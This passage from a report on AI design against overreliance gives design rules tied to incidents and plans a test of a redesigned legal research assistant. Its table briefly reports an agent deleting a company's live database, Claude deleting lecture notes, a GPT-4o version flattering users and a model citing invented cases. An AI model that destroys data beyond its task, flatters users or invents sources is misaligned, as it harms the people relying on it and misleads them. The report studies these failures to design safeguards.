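Users may dislike the designs that protect them best. When the AI was wrong in the meal experiment, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In another experiment, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, people choosing a car were more satisfied with an AI search tool even when it made their decisions less accurate. A company that picks designs by satisfaction ratings would tend to discard the ones that help users catch errors.

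A company also has a commercial interest in keeping its product easy to use, because every extra step gives customers a reason to leave. But liability can make extra steps worthwhile. Srinivasan and Thomason note that the maker of an assistant for clinicians may worry more about overreliance than about rejected advice. An airline that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a similar reason to accept some extra steps.

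### Design rules

The table links each rule to a case. "Tested" means an experiment compared the design, or something close to it, with an alternative. "Inferred" means the rule follows from what went wrong in the case.

| Rule | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure attention itself, not a token of it | Tesla's Autopilot detected the Mountain View driver's hands for 34 of his last 60 seconds, but he had been playing a game | Inferred |
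| Limit use to conditions the system can handle | Autopilot ran at 69 mph on a Florida road with 34 side roads and driveways | Inferred |
| Name the product for what it does | California objected to the name "Autopilot" for a system that drivers must supervise | Inferred |
| Let the system return "no answer" | Michigan's software listed 243 candidates for a poor image of a thief, including Robert Williams | Partly tested |
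| Link each claim to a record outside the model | Steven Schwartz cited a case he could not find | Tested |
| For serious decisions, let people judge before they see the AI's output | Katherine Johnston allegedly knew about the face recognition match before she picked Williams | Tested |
| Ask what the user plans to do with the answer | A man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT | Inferred |
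| Scale confirmation to the harm an action can do | An agent deleted PocketOS's live database during a routine task | Inferred |
| Make actions reversible | Dropbox kept the lecture notes that Claude deleted | Inferred |
| Do not train on approval alone | OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users | Partly tested |

The experiment with Theta supports the rule on links. Letting people answer first was one of the three kinds of friction in the meal experiment. The evidence for letting a system give no answer is more limited. Blanchard and colleagues report that users behave differently when a system states that it has no data. The evidence on training comes from OpenAI's account of its withdrawn update and from experiments with flattering chatbots, but neither compared the same model trained with and without user ratings.

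A tested rule is not always safer than an inferred one. The tested rules depend on how people react, which may change with the task or after months of use. Some inferred rules work even if nobody is paying attention. If a car blocks Autosteer on unsuitable roads, an inattentive driver cannot use it there, and a backup that the agent cannot reach will remain intact after a careless approval. Engineers can test such limits without a psychology experiment, although they still need to check whether users will switch them off or work around them.

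The rule about names is less certain because it depends entirely on how people interpret a word. Choosing an accurate name takes little effort, but designers can't count on it to make drivers watch the road. Asking about the user's purpose also needs testing, because if a chatbot questioned every request, people would soon learn to give whatever reply gets them an answer.

### A worked redesign: a legal research assistant

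Suppose a lawyer asks an AI research assistant for cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing it. The assistant writes a confident summary that cites three cases, and a line at the bottom of the screen advises her to check important information. One of the cases does not exist, and another is real but concerns a different question. The lawyer can't find the nonexistent case, assumes her database is incomplete, and cites all three in her court filing.

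The redesign changes four things:

1. Before the answer appears, ordinary software looks up each citation in a database of court records. It compares the name, court, date and page, and moves any case that fails to a separate list headed "No matching record".
2. For each case it finds, the screen displays the passage that is supposed to support the claim. The software copies this text from the court's decision, so the model cannot reword it. The label is "Found in court records", because "Verified" would suggest that somebody had checked what the case means.
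3. If the search finds no supporting case, the answer begins with that fact and lists any decisions that go the other way.
4. When the lawyer copies a citation into a court filing, the assistant shows the passage again and asks whether it supports her sentence. She can browse and read without any prompts.

The lookup checks for invented cases, and the displayed passage makes real ones easier to check. The question appears when the lawyer can see the evidence and a mistake is about to have serious consequences. She sees it only once for each citation she files, which should slow the habit of clicking through, though only a test can show whether it does.

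For the test, researchers recruit 240 lawyers and randomly give half of them the old screen and half the new one. Everyone works on invented clients' cases, so no planted error can reach a real court. Each lawyer receives 20 citations and decides whether to file or reject each one:

| Citations | Per lawyer | Per group | What they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in the database | 14 | 1,680 | Whether lawyers keep good cases |
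| Sound, missing from the database | 2 | 240 | Whether they reject a real case because the lookup failed |
| Invented | 2 | 240 | Whether they file a case despite the failed lookup |
| Real, but misdescribed | 2 | 240 | Whether they read the passage |

In this test, overreliance means filing a false citation and underreliance means rejecting a sound one. To pass, the new screen must keep overreliance below 10% for invented cases and for misdescribed ones separately, since a combined rate could hide a bad result on either. It must also keep underreliance below 10%, because otherwise it could pass by making lawyers suspicious of every citation.

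The limits come from a rough estimate of harm. If 2% of the assistant's citations are false and a filing contains ten, the chance that at least one false citation reaches the court is about 7.7% at 40% overreliance and about 2% at 10%. If the redesign also raised underreliance from 5% to 10%, lawyers would reject about one more sound case in every two filings. If each takes 15 minutes to replace, that adds about seven minutes per filing, which most firms would presumably accept to avoid a sanction.

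The result must also be clear enough not to be luck, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval has to fall below the limit. If lawyers file 12 of the 240 invented cases, the rate is 5% and the upper end is just under 9%, so the screen passes. If they file 20, the rate is 8.3%, but the upper end is about 12% and the screen fails. (The real intervals would be somewhat wider, because each lawyer contributes two invented cases.)

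One in five citations in this test is false, far more than in a good product, and lawyers who notice several errors will become more careful. The researchers should therefore let the lawyers use the assistant for a month and then plant one false citation among 50 sound ones. Overreliance in this second stage better reflects ordinary use, and the same 10% limit should apply. The researchers should also record how long each filing takes and whether lawyers scroll through the passages, but satisfaction ratings should not decide the result.

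A failed test would point to what needs changing. If lawyers file invented cases despite the failed lookup, the assistant should keep those cases out of the filing until the lawyer supplies a copy of the decision. If they reject sound cases that are missing from the database, the company needs better court records more than another warning. If they file misdescribed cases with the contradicting passage on the screen, they are answering the question without considering it, and the designers could instead ask them to select the sentence that supports their claim.
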